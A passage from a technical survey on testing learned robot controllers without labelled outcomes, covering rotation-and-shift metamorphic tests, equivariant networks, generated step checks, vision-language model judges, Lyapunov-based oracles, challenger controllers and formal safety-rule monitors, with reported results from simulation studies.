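If we rotate the whole world a quarter turn anticlockwise about the floor's origin, the map's origin moves to (0, 10) and the waypoint should be at (0, 11). The correct program rotates (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then adds (0, 10). The faulty program adds first, giving (1, 10), and then rotates the result to (−10, 1). The robot drives to the wrong place, so the two paths do not match. A robot with a learned controller can have the same fault if the software around the controller converts coordinates in the wrong order.

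It is unclear how many faults the rotation-and-shift check catches that the other checks would miss. The verifier rejected all 1,480 deliberately wrong repairs, but it rejects a repair that fails any one of several checks: unit tests, 21 hidden missions, limits on the robot's settings, or the rotation-and-shift check. The hidden missions use routes at different angles, so they can reveal many coordinate faults by themselves. All the wrong repairs also left the original fault in place, and some changed nothing.

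The coding models' results put an upper limit on how much the rotation-and-shift check contributed. Five models each attempted 94 tasks with two sets of tools. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest model, 90% of repairs passed the hidden missions with either set, but only 73% and 72% passed everything. The check could therefore have changed the outcome for at most 17% or 18% of its repairs, and the unit tests and limits on settings may account for most of those failures. For the other four models, the gap was never more than about one percentage point.

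Such a check would miss, for example, three wrong edits that the verifier accepted. Two of them made the robot spin on the spot after it reached its goal. The robot spins in both worlds without changing position, so the paths still agree. The third, in an earlier set of tasks, disabled the part of the program that turns the robot on the spot when it faces too far away from its route. None of the missions started with the robot facing in such a direction. Rotating the world doesn't change the angle between the robot and the route, so the tester needs a source run that starts with the robot facing too far away from its route.

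The check also can't detect a missing speed limit that affects every direction equally. In one of Dan's faults, the robot no longer slows down while turning towards a distant waypoint. This fault remained in all 38 accepted repairs of two-fault programs that contained it. With only this fault, the robot still completed every hidden mission.

These faults are real in the sense that Dan knows what was changed, but all the results come from simulation. The simulated robot lacks a physical robot's motor delays, which can make a small steering error grow into an oscillation.

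### Earlier tests on simulated drones

In 2017, Mikael Lindvall and colleagues built a framework that generated tests for simulated drones from situations in which the drones should behave equivalently. According to Adigun and colleagues, the framework showed potential for finding corner cases, unusual situations that a system may handle badly. A corner case is worth investigating, but it isn't a confirmed fault.

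Adigun and colleagues reversed a drone's route but left the obstacles in place, and the outward and return flights differed widely after this incomplete transformation. The drone typically made about 12 avoidance manoeuvres on the way out and 6 on the way back. In one test, it flew 190 metres in 252 seconds on the way out and 127 metres in 76 seconds on the way back. If the researchers had required equal numbers of manoeuvres, as they first planned, these flights would have violated the relation without proving a fault.

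The researchers did find a software fault during these tests. While avoiding an obstacle, a drone would suddenly record that it had reached its waypoints and land, although none was nearby. One of the software's developers suggested that the drone stop pursuing waypoints while avoiding an obstacle, and after this change the researchers couldn't reproduce the problem. However, they describe the fault as something they observed, not as the result of a violated geometric relation.

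Another problem arose when two identical drones flew to the same target from different starting places. Sometimes they kept dodging each other in the same direction and moved further and further away from the target. One such test took over 13 minutes, while most tests took between one and three. The two drones in each test usually took about the same time, though, so a relation that compared their times would not have revealed the problem. These drones ran conventional software in a simulator, so the result is weak evidence of how often learned controllers behave this way.

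### Adding, scaling and delaying a request

Instead of transforming the scene, a tester can transform what the robot has to do. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming*, tested conventional controllers that follow a reference signal, such as the altitude a drone should have at each moment. Let r(t) be the reference and G[r](t) the altitude that the drone actually reaches. The three relations are

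G[r₁ + r₂](t) = G[r₁](t) + G[r₂](t)

G[αr](t) = αG[r](t)

G[r(t + δ)](t) = G[r](t + δ).

Adding two references should add the resulting movements, scaling a reference should scale the movement, and shifting a reference in time should shift the movement by the same amount. Engineers often assume the whole system follows these rules when they design controllers, because they can then use control theory to guarantee how the system will behave.

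Only the time shift is a symmetry of the kind discussed so far. If a drone hovers for five more seconds before it starts, the physics is the same and it can still fly the same path, provided that any deadline moves too and the battery has enough charge. Scaling changes the task. If a drone climbs one metre in two seconds and the tester doubles the reference, the relation requires it to climb two metres in the same time. If its motors can't lift it that fast, it will violate the relation whatever controller it uses.

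A violation therefore shows that the system has left the range in which the linear assumption holds. Mandrioli and colleagues looked for violations in simulations of a small drone, a car engine and a light aircraft. Very large or sudden references break the assumption easily, but nobody expects the system to follow them. Their search program therefore combined small, simple references into complicated ones and favoured those that violated the relations while the system still followed them fairly closely. For the drone, this meant an average error of no more than about 15 centimetres. The drone's actual flight differed from the predicted flight by an average of 14 centimetres with the search, compared with 6 centimetres with random combinations.

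Some of the violations pointed to undesirable behaviour. In one test, the drone lost altitude when it tilted to move sideways, which the researchers traced to an interaction between its altitude and horizontal controllers. In another, the aircraft's altitude oscillated slightly. A third case is more ambiguous, because the engine followed the requested speed more closely than the relation predicted but overshot the predicted speed. The researchers count this as a failure because the predicted response was smoother and would put less stress on the engine, but someone who cared only about reaching the requested speed might prefer the actual response.

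The addition and scaling relations are poor tests for most learned controllers. Neural networks are usually nonlinear, and their developers seldom promise that doubling a request will double the movement, so even good controllers would often violate these relations. Each search for violations also took roughly 2,240 simulated runs, far too many for most physical robots.

The time shift is more useful. A tester can have a robot wait in a stable position for five seconds before giving it the task, then compare its success rate with runs without the wait. If the robot does worse after waiting and nothing else changed, the controller may be relying on a clock or on memory that built up during the pause.

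## Does building symmetry into a controller make the test unnecessary?

Developers can use a task's symmetry to build a controller as well as to test it. If the design forces the controller to treat equivalent situations alike, a metamorphic test of the controller alone will find little, although the controller can still behave badly in all of those situations. The test is still useful for the complete robot, because the cameras, planner and motors around the controller may not share its symmetry.

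### Four ways to make behaviour consistent

The simplest way to build in symmetry is to describe the scene relative to the robot. In the flat-floor scene, the goal is 5 metres straight ahead of the robot, and the centre of the box is 2.2 metres away, 10 degrees to the right. These numbers are the same after the quarter turn and the shift. A controller that receives only relative positions therefore gets identical inputs in both scenes and chooses the same action.

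Reflection still changes these inputs because it puts the box on the left. Abreu and colleagues describe a remedy for a robot that throws a ball with one arm and steadies itself with the other. The software labels the arms "throwing" and "stabilising" instead of "left" and "right", then converts the controller's commands back to left and right.

Developers can also add transformed copies of past runs to the training data, as Hadjiloizou and colleagues did with their rotated letters. The controller then has to learn the symmetry along with the task. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022) note in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* that a controller trained this way is only approximately equivariant.

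Training on transformed copies can make a controller worse if it can't tell which version of the task it faces. Bao and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots with a failed joint in the left front leg, and added transformed copies in which the failure was in another leg. The controllers had no direct information about which joint had failed. Among controllers without a memory, those trained with the copies did worse on left-front failures and walked with short, cautious steps. Controllers with a memory could infer the failure from recent movements, and the copies did not lower their performance.

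A third method adds a penalty for inconsistency to the quantity that training minimises. A common penalty is the average of

‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖²,

the squared difference between the action in the transformed state and the transformed action. The training program can compute it without any extra runs. Developers can change the weight of the penalty during training, but a penalty doesn't guarantee a symmetric controller.

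The remaining method does give a guarantee, because it restricts the network to equivariant functions.

### Sharing weights between left and right

Suppose a robot can step left or right, and its only input x is how many metres the target lies to its right (negative if it lies to the left). A very small network gives each action a score, and the robot takes the action with the higher score:

left = ax + b, right = cx + d.

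Mirroring the scene changes x to −x and should swap the two scores. The left score at −x must therefore equal the right score at x, so −ax + b = cx + d for every x. This requires c = −a and d = b, which leaves two weights instead of four:

left = ax + b, right = −ax + b.

With a = −2 and b = 0.1, a target 0.3 metres to the right gives scores of −0.5 for left and 0.7 for right. A target 0.3 metres to the left gives the same two scores the other way round. If training raises the left score for a target on the left, it raises the right score for the mirrored target by the same amount, so the robot learns both cases from one example. (At x = 0 the scores tie, and the robot needs some other way to choose a side.)

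Larger networks extend this idea to their inner layers. For quarter turns, the inner values come in sets of four, with one value for each orientation, and turning the input cycles the values within each set. A stack of such layers is equivariant as a whole.

The guarantee holds for any weights, including bad ones. With a = 2, for example, the robot passes every mirror test even though it steps away from every target.

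In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues introduced MDP homomorphic networks. The name comes from Ravindran and Barto's term for mappings that merge equivalent states and actions. Abreu and colleagues write that an algorithm can construct these networks for a given group of rotations or reflections. The early experiments used small problems such as grid worlds.

Wang, Walters and Platt extended the approach to robot arms that work from depth images. Their networks use a finite set of rotations to approximate SO(2), the group of all rotations in a plane. Each image is centred on the gripper, which accounts for shifts, so the network only has to account for rotations. When the image turns, the commanded horizontal movement turns with it, while the commands for height, grip and wrist rotation stay the same. The equivariant networks learned from fewer trials than several methods that used transformed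 images. *Equivariant Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies similar networks to learning from recorded data, using eight rotations 45 degrees apart.

### What a penalty can achieve

Reflex, the method by Zhen and colleagues, penalises inconsistency under reflection in both the controller's actions and the training program's estimates of how good each state is. They tested it on six simulated tasks. Three involve balancing one, two or three poles on a cart, two involve a two-legged walker, and one involves a four-legged robot called Ant. The table shows the average returns from PPO, a standard training algorithm, with and without the penalties.

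| Task | PPO | PPO with Reflex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | 795.7 | 893.2 | 12% |
| Two poles | 5,893.6 | 6,174.6 | 5% |
| Three poles | 144.4 | 154.8 | 7% |
| WalkerRun | 147.6 | 182.5 | 24% |
| Walker2d | 2,724.1 | 3,672.5 | 35% |
| Ant | 2,808.7 | 3,729.2 | 33% |

Each average covers five training runs, which varied widely. For Ant, the spread was about 1,000 points without the penalties and 670 with them. Some of the individual gains may therefore be due to chance, though all six results were improvements. With SAC, another standard algorithm, the gains were 12% for Walker2d, 13% for Ant and less than 10% for the other tasks. The researchers also tried adding noise to the states or rescaling them at random, neither of which is a symmetry of these tasks. Both gave unstable results and sometimes did worse than leaving the states unchanged.

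These results concern returns and learning speed, so they don't show how symmetric the finished controllers were. In the PPO version, the weight of the penalties shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training, so the controller can become asymmetric again. A metamorphic test can therefore still find asymmetric behaviour in a controller trained this way.

### Exact symmetry in a closed loop

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Hongbo Wang, 2026) studies a control system in which an equivariant network is only one part. The network predicts the effect of an action, and a separate planner uses these predictions to choose actions. The planner tries random sequences of actions, keeps the ones with the best predicted results, and searches again near those. In the main experiment, the system turned a block to a required angle in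 PushT, a simulated pushing task.

Wang trained an equivariant network and an ordinary network with 5.6 times as many parameters on a limited range of orientations. Each network then attempted 48 tasks twice, once in a familiar orientation and once with the whole scene, including the goal, rotated to an unfamiliar one. Both attempts used the same random seeds. The physics of PushT is symmetric away from the walls, so both versions of a task were equally difficult. Comparing the two attempts at each task therefore removed the variation between easy and hard tasks.

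The first planner shared the symmetry because it searched equally in all directions, its random numbers rotated with the scene, and it limited only the overall size of a command. With the equivariant network, the error in the block's angle averaged 7.28 degrees in every orientation, and no pair differed by more than 0.00005 degrees. With the ordinary network, the error was 3.68 degrees larger in unfamiliar orientations (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 6.02).

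A second planner limited the two components of each command separately, which breaks the symmetry. If each component can be at most 1, the diagonal command (1, 1) is allowed, but turning it by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), which exceeds the limit. With this planner, individual results for the equivariant network differed by up to 34 degrees between orientations, although the network was unchanged. Because these differences largely cancelled out, a tester who looked only at the average (−0.71 degrees, with a confidence interval that included zero) would have missed them.

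A quarter turn only swaps the two components and changes one sign, so testing with quarter turns alone can't reveal this problem. The tester also has to find out what imposes the limit. If the motors do, the task itself isn't symmetric under a 45-degree turn, and the validity check should reject that test. If only the planner does, the test result reflects a real asymmetry in the control system.

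Training an ordinary network on rotated copies brought it close to exact symmetry. In a closed-loop comparison with three training seeds, its error was still about 7% higher in the rotated tasks, while the equivariant network's error did not increase.

Errors can be equal across all versions of a task and still be large. In another experiment, with three-dimensional objects, the equivariant system ended 16.1 degrees from the required orientation in all five versions of the task. The ordinary system's errors were 15.2, 16.6, 14.0, 26.8 and 48.7 degrees. The ordinary system was far less consistent and much worse overall, but it was more accurate than the equivariant system in two of the five versions.

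### Where faults can still arise

Wang points out that when a theorem guarantees equal errors, measuring them only checks the code. A difference would mean that some part of the program doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. A metamorphic test has the same role for a robot with an equivariant network, where the most likely faults are in the parts around the network.

Preprocessing can break the symmetry even when the network is perfectly equivariant. Many training programs subtract from each input its average over the training data. Suppose the two-action robot met more targets on its right than on its left during training, so that the average of x was 0.2. For a target 0.1 metres to the right, the network receives −0.1 and the robot incorrectly steps left. For the mirrored target, the network receives −0.3 and the robot correctly steps left. The mirror test exposes this fault. More training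 can't repair it, because targets 0.1 and 0.3 metres to the right become −0.1 and 0.1, and the shared weights force opposite actions for these two inputs.

Cropping an image can have a similar effect. If a square image covers 20 centimetres in each direction from the gripper, an object 18 centimetres east and 18 centimetres north is just inside one corner. After a 45-degree turn, the object is 25 centimetres due north and out of view. Wang, Walters and Platt require the gripper's fingers and any object they hold to stay visible, but an obstacle near the edge can still disappear.

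Building eight rotations into a network also guarantees symmetry only at multiples of 45 degrees. At 22.5 degrees, halfway between two of them, the robot's behaviour depends on what the network has learned, so this angle is a better test than another multiple of 45.

Memory can break the symmetry if it contains observations or commands from an earlier scene. Hardware can break it too. For example, if a calibration error places the centre of the image two centimetres east of the gripper, the robot stops two centimetres short of an apple to the east and overshoots one to the west by the same distance. An equivariant network can't learn to correct this, because the correction would have to point east in every version of the scene.

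Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NOETHER*, inserted faults into an equivariant network to see which ones metamorphic tests would find. The network was a classifier, not a controller, and assigned sets of 64 points in space to one of five shapes, such as a sphere or a cone, with 93% accuracy. They made 20 faulty versions, five for each of four kinds of fault, and tested them with five metamorphic relations.

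| Inserted fault | Versions detected |
|---|---|
| A layer that breaks equivariance | 2 of 5 |
| A wrong sign in the training objective | 0 of 5 |
| Reduced numerical precision | 0 of 5 |
| A wrong sign in the training updates | 5 of 5 |

The rotation relation found only two of the five faults it was meant to find. The faults in the last row all violated a relation about the training process, but the researchers had paired that relation with that kind of fault in advance, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how well the method finds faults in general. None of the relations detected a wrong sign in the training objective. A classifier with reversed scores gives the same wrong answer however the shape is turned, just as the two-action robot with a = 2 always steps away from the target.

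Stricter tolerances would have caught some of the precision faults but would also have raised more false alarms. These numbers come from one small network with handmade faults, so they can't be used to predict detection rates for robots.

### The cost of a false symmetry

Building in a symmetry that the task doesn't have causes errors that training can't remove. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the three cases named in its title.

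- Equivariance is correct for x and g if gx also occurs and f(gx) = gf(x).
- It is incorrect if gx occurs but f(gx) ≠ gf(x).
- It is extrinsic if gx never occurs.

Their example is a program that reads handwritten digits and gives the same answer when an image is turned upside down. This is correct for 0 but incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9. An upside-down 4 isn't a digit, so for 4 the equivariance is extrinsic.

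For the incorrect case, they prove a lower limit on the error. A network that ignores the transformation must give the same answer to all the inputs that the transformation connects, so it can do no better than choose the most common right answer. The same argument applies to the two-action robot. Suppose stepping right is always correct because of an unseen wall on the left, and 40% of targets lie on the left and 60% on the right, at matching distances. The shared weights force opposite actions for mirrored targets, so the robot must be wrong at least 40% of the time, whereas an ordinary network could learn to step right every time.

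The effect of extrinsic equivariance is less clear. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that it can help a network learn, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues later proved that it can also do harm. An extrinsic follow-up run puts the robot in a situation it would never meet in use. A violation there may reveal a real weakness, but fixing it won't make the robot more successful at its work.

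### Switching the symmetry off where it fails

Since symmetry often fails only in certain places, such as near an obstacle, Chang and colleagues use it selectively. They train two estimates of how good each action is, Q_E, which respects the symmetry, and Q_N, which is unrestricted. A switch λ combines them:

Q(s, a) = (1 − λ(s, a)) Q_E(s, a) + λ(s, a) Q_N(s, a).

The switch, λ, is trained using the disagreement between the symmetric and unrestricted predictors, which also helps to map doubtful regions. λ should be 1 where the two predictions are unusually far apart, and 0 elsewhere. When it is 1, training uses the unrestricted estimate. The controller also has a symmetric and an unrestricted network, and it uses the unrestricted one if the symmetry appears to fail for any action in the current state.

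In a grid world without obstacles, this method did as well as a strictly symmetric one. As the researchers added obstacles, the strictly symmetric method deteriorated much faster than the others, while the switching method kept its high returns. The results on simulated robots were more mixed:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Ant | Switching learned fastest and finished best |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Switching learned fastest, but an ordinary controller finished slightly higher |
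| Swimmer, where symmetry is nearly exact | Strict symmetry finished best |
| Fetch Reach, a simple reaching task | Switching and strict symmetry did about equally well |
| UR5e Reach, with free gripper orientation | Strict symmetry became unstable or failed; switching did best |

The method takes longer to train, and it helps little where something like gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere. It also no longer guarantees symmetric behaviour, because the switch is an ordinary network that may select the symmetric controller in one scene and the unrestricted one in an equivalent scene. A metamorphic test can find such cases. The robot sets the switch at random, with a learned probability, so the tester has to run each scene several times.

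### Retraining on violations

When a test finds violations, developers can add them to the training data and retrain the controller. The safest way is to learn from the better run of each pair. If the arm lifts the apple in the source run but fails in the turned scene, the transformed source run demonstrates how to succeed there, provided that the replay works. Averaging the two runs' actions or penalising their difference can make the good behaviour worse.

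Suppose a controller succeeds in 90% of the original tasks and 70% of the rotated ones. If retraining changes both rates to 75%, the difference disappears, but the average success rate falls from 80% to 75%. Zhen and colleagues found that penalizing inconsistency too heavily can reduce performance in this way. A penalty weight of 0.1 gave the best returns, while weights of 0.25 and 0.5 made training unstable and gave the worst.

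The number of violations can rise as a controller improves, because chance disagreements between independent runs are most common at a success rate of 50%. If a controller's success rate rises from 10% to 50% in both scenes, the share of paired runs that disagree rises from 18% to 50%. Developers should compare the success rates in both scenes before and after retraining, using starting states and rotations that were not in the training data.

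## How else can a robot be judged without labelled outcomes?

A metamorphic test misses any fault that affects every version of a task equally. Other methods can find some of these faults because they compare a run with, for example, a description of the goal, a second controller or a safety rule, rather than with a transformed copy of the run. These methods need different kinds of information and make different kinds of mistakes.

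### Checking where the objects end up

A goal check reads the simulator's state at the end of a run to determine whether the robot succeeded. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to store a bowl in a drawer. Its hand-written conditions are that the bowl is inside the drawer and the drawer is closed.

Goal checks detect unfinished tasks and misplaced objects, but not how the objects got there. In many of the runs that passed in an earlier study, the robot dropped the object outside the cabinet, next to the open door, then pushed it inside by closing the door.

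The simulator functions that a check relies on can also be wrong. One function used an object's height above the ground to test whether a robot had lifted it. In some scenes the required height was lower than the tabletop, so an object lying on the table counted as lifted.

### Generating a check for every step

MANGO uses AI models to write more detailed checks from the instruction. It splits "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into four steps: open the fridge, pick up the bottle, put it in the fridge and close the fridge. The robot may do the first two in either order, but must then do the other two in sequence. One model uses the simulator's functions to write a condition for each step, other models check these for mistakes, and another accepts the result or sends it back.

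The researchers tried this on 34 tasks from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. The simulator could execute 79% of the checks generated for LIBERO and 93% of those for RoboCasa. When a single model did each stage without review, these figures fell to 11% and 1%.

The researchers then compared the working checks with the benchmarks' own goal checks on 2,814 runs. The verdicts agreed in 91% of runs, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because the benchmarks' checks were sometimes wrong. In 25 of the 263 disagreements, the generated check correctly rejected a badly executed run that the benchmark's check had accepted, such as one where the door pushed the bottle inside. (The paper's text gives 48, but its table gives 25 for the tasks concerned.) In another 85 disagreements, the generated check used a simulator function with the wrong parameters.

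The two checks disagreed on 48 runs in which the object landed in a container and bounced out again. The goal check rejected these runs and the generated check passed them. Valle and colleagues think the generated check was right, because they blame the bounce on unrealistic physics. But a check that counts a step as done once its condition has been true would presumably also pass a robot that threw the object in too hard.

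When a run fails, MANGO also reports the first step that went wrong. It identified that step correctly in 78% of 336 failed runs, up from 50% before the researchers corrected two faulty simulator functions, including the one for lifting.

### Judging the video

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *VISOR* gives such a model the frames of a video and the robot's instruction, and asks whether the robot succeeded. This method doesn't need the simulator's state or code written for each task. The study tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 1,032 simulated runs, half of them successful, and repeated every judgement ten times.

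| Task | GPT-4.1: successes accepted | GPT-4.1: failures accepted | Gemini: successes accepted | Gemini: failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 25% | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Pick up | 54% | 16% | 84% | 54% |
| Put in | 74% | 2% | 65% | 18% |
| Put on | 75% | 3% | 87% | 42% |

(The study reports precision and recall. The shares of accepted failures follow from these, because each task had as many failures as successes.)

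GPT-4.1 rejected three quarters of the good "move near" runs, and Gemini accepted more than half of the bad ones. The models sometimes accepted a run where the robot had taken the wrong can. When asked to grade the quality of a run, they often missed slight collisions, unstable grasps and events in the middle of the video.

The models' confidence doesn't help much in identifying their mistakes. When judging success, GPT-4.1 gave its answers an average probability of about 98% or more, and Gemini gave nearly 100%. *VISOR* suggests letting the two models vote. Requiring both to accept a run would let fewer failures pass, but it would also reject at least three quarters of the good "move near" runs. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

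### Testing the training software

A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. It behaves like the energy of a marble in a bowl, which friction reduces until the marble rests at the bottom. For example, suppose a cart is 2 metres from its target and its controller halves the distance at each step. The square of the distance is then a Lyapunov function, with values 4, 1, 0.25 and so on. If a bug makes the controller push the cart away from the target, the number rises.

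In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (2025), Zhang, Song and colleagues use this idea to test the program that trains controllers. They generate 20 simple artificial systems, each with a known Lyapunov function and a known controller that makes the function's value fall. The training program has to learn a controller for each system, with a higher reward for lower values of the function. The test then runs each learned controller from 800 random states and counts how often the value falls at the next step. If too few of the 20 controllers pass, the test reports a bug in the training program.

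The tester only needs to run the program. The method can find an error in how the program updates a network, but it doesn't test the robot's own controller, so it can't find a bad reward or a miscalibrated camera. It can also raise a false alarm when a correct program learns a good but imperfect controller.

Zhang and colleagues tested 56 buggy and 56 bug-free versions of three training algorithms. Three of the buggy versions contained real bugs from the software's history, and the researchers inserted the bugs in the others. On average across 15 settings of the two pass marks, the method classified 75% of the versions correctly and detected 56% of the buggy ones, and 95% of its alarms were correct.

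The setting that found the most bugs detected 45 of the 56, but it also flagged 15 bug-free versions. All 15 were versions of one algorithm, TD3, and the setting flagged every buggy version of TD3 too. A more lenient setting found 34 bugs with no false alarms. However, the bug-free versions were copies of only three programs with irrelevant instructions added, so this is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Three people who judged recorded runs did no better than chance, flagging 38 of the buggy versions and 38 of the bug-free ones.

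### Comparing two controllers

A tester can also run two controllers from the same starting state. If the second collects a higher average return, the first falls short of the best possible return by at least that difference. This test requires a reward and a second controller that is sometimes better, but it doesn't require a symmetry.

In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) train the second controller, called the challenger, on recorded runs of the first. In five simulated tasks, two-hour searches found an average of 2,518 starting states per task from which the challenger scored higher. Any improvement counted, so in MountainCar, where a car loses one point per step until it reaches a hilltop, arriving one step sooner was enough. The 3,752 states found there fell into only 58 distinct regions. Still, further training on the challenger's better runs raised the first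 controller's average return in all five tasks, including by 12% for a two-legged walker.

He and colleagues treat a challenger's failure to win as confirmation that the tested controller is close to optimal, but the two controllers may have the same fault. If their reward ignores contact with the table, for example, both may learn to scrape along it. These challengers are especially likely to share faults with the tested controller because they learn from its runs.

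Suppose two controllers each fail in 10% of tasks, and the tester notices one controller's failure only when the other succeeds. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail in 1% of tasks, so the comparison misses one in ten of the first controller's failures. If a shared cause makes both fail in the same 8% of tasks, the comparison misses at least eight in ten.

A rotation test itself compares two controllers, the tested one and π′, which is the tested controller applied to the turned-back scene. π′ takes almost no work to build, but it shares every fault that doesn't depend on orientation. Two controllers built by separate teams, with different training data, rewards and sensors, should share fewer faults. This is an inference that the results from He and colleagues can't confirm, because none of their challengers was independent.

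### Safety rules during a run

A formal safety rule sets conditions that must hold throughout a run, not only at the end. One rule in *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) forbids collisions and unsafe contact at every step. Another requires that once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until release.

A program translates each rule into a small state machine. The machine for the grasp rule waits until the robot grasps something, then monitors the grasp and returns to waiting after a proper release. If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, the machine records a violation. It reads the contacts, the gripper and the movement of the objects at every time step, so it can report a violation while the robot is still moving. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of monitoring to make a robot replan.

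The same rules can also score recorded runs. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies eight kinds of rule, with limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object that isn't part of the task, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object in the gripper. A rule applies only where the task allows it, since some tasks, such as putting a bottle in a wine rack, require the robot to tilt the object. The limits come from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar references, whereas percentile-based tolerances come from the tested controllers' own behaviour.

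Nine controllers in a simulated kitchen broke at least one rule in 38 to 56% of their successful runs, depending on the controller. On simpler tabletop tasks, fifteen controllers with success rates above 90% broke a rule in 18 to 28% of their runs. *OopsieVerse* (2026), which used a simulator that calculates damage, similarly found that the VLA model GR00T often completed household tasks but damaged something on the way.

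These rates depend on the limits, and a monitor can't detect a hazard that nobody has written a rule for. It can also miss an event that a rule does cover. According to *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), which tests robots that navigate by instructions, some software infers a collision when the robot fails to move, so it misses collisions in which the robot slides along the obstacle. Huang and colleagues ignore some very short signals to suppress simulator noise, but this might also hide a brief knock.

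### An arm that strikes the table

Suppose an arm picks up an apple and puts it in a bowl, but hits the table on the way with a force of 250 newtons. The table below shows which methods would detect the collision if it happened only in the original scene, and which would detect it if it also happened in every rotated version. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, since no experiment has tested them all on such a run.

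| Method | Strike in the original scene only | Strike in every version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal check | No | No |
| Step-by-step checks for picking and placing | No | No |
| Vision-language model | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Lyapunov-based test | No, it doesn't examine the run | No |
| Second controller, scored on success | No | No |
| Second controller, contact also penalised | Yes, if it avoids the strike | Yes, if it avoids the strike |
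| Safety rule with a 200-newton limit | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation test, scored on success | No | No |
| Rotation test, contact also penalised | Yes | No |

A vision-language model may output "successful" even if the strike is visible, because the apple is in the bowl. The tester has to ask about contact separately, and *VISOR*'s results on slight collisions suggest that the answer won't be reliable. A rotation test that compares paths might detect the strike, but only if the impact pushes the arm off course by more than the test's tolerance.

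If the arm strikes the table in every version, the rotation test can't detect the strike, because the penalty is the same in each run. The safety rule still can, because it compares the force with a fixed limit. If the force is only 150 newtons, the safety rule misses the strike. A rotation test that penalises contact can still detect it if at least one version avoids contact. That version also shows that the strike was avoidable, which the safety rule can't show.

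### Which methods to combine

The best evidence is for combining goal checks with safety rules, because Fan and colleagues found many successful runs that broke a safety rule. The evidence for adding metamorphic relations to goal checks is weaker, because the metamorphic tests of VLA models by Valle and colleagues don't show how many of the additional violations were false alarms.

Adding a rotation test to a safety rule should help find faults that depend on orientation and stay below the rule's limit. Adding an independently built controller should help find faults that occur in every orientation. Both are inferences from the table-strike example. The Lyapunov-based test is worth adding mainly when the training software is new or has recently changed, because it is designed to detect bugs in that software.

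Methods that rely on the same information can fail together. The faulty lifting function in the *MANGO* study would mislead any check that used it, whether a person or an AI model wrote the check. If the simulator doesn't register the arm's contact with the table, the safety rule and the contact penalty both miss the strike, though a video of the run might still show it.
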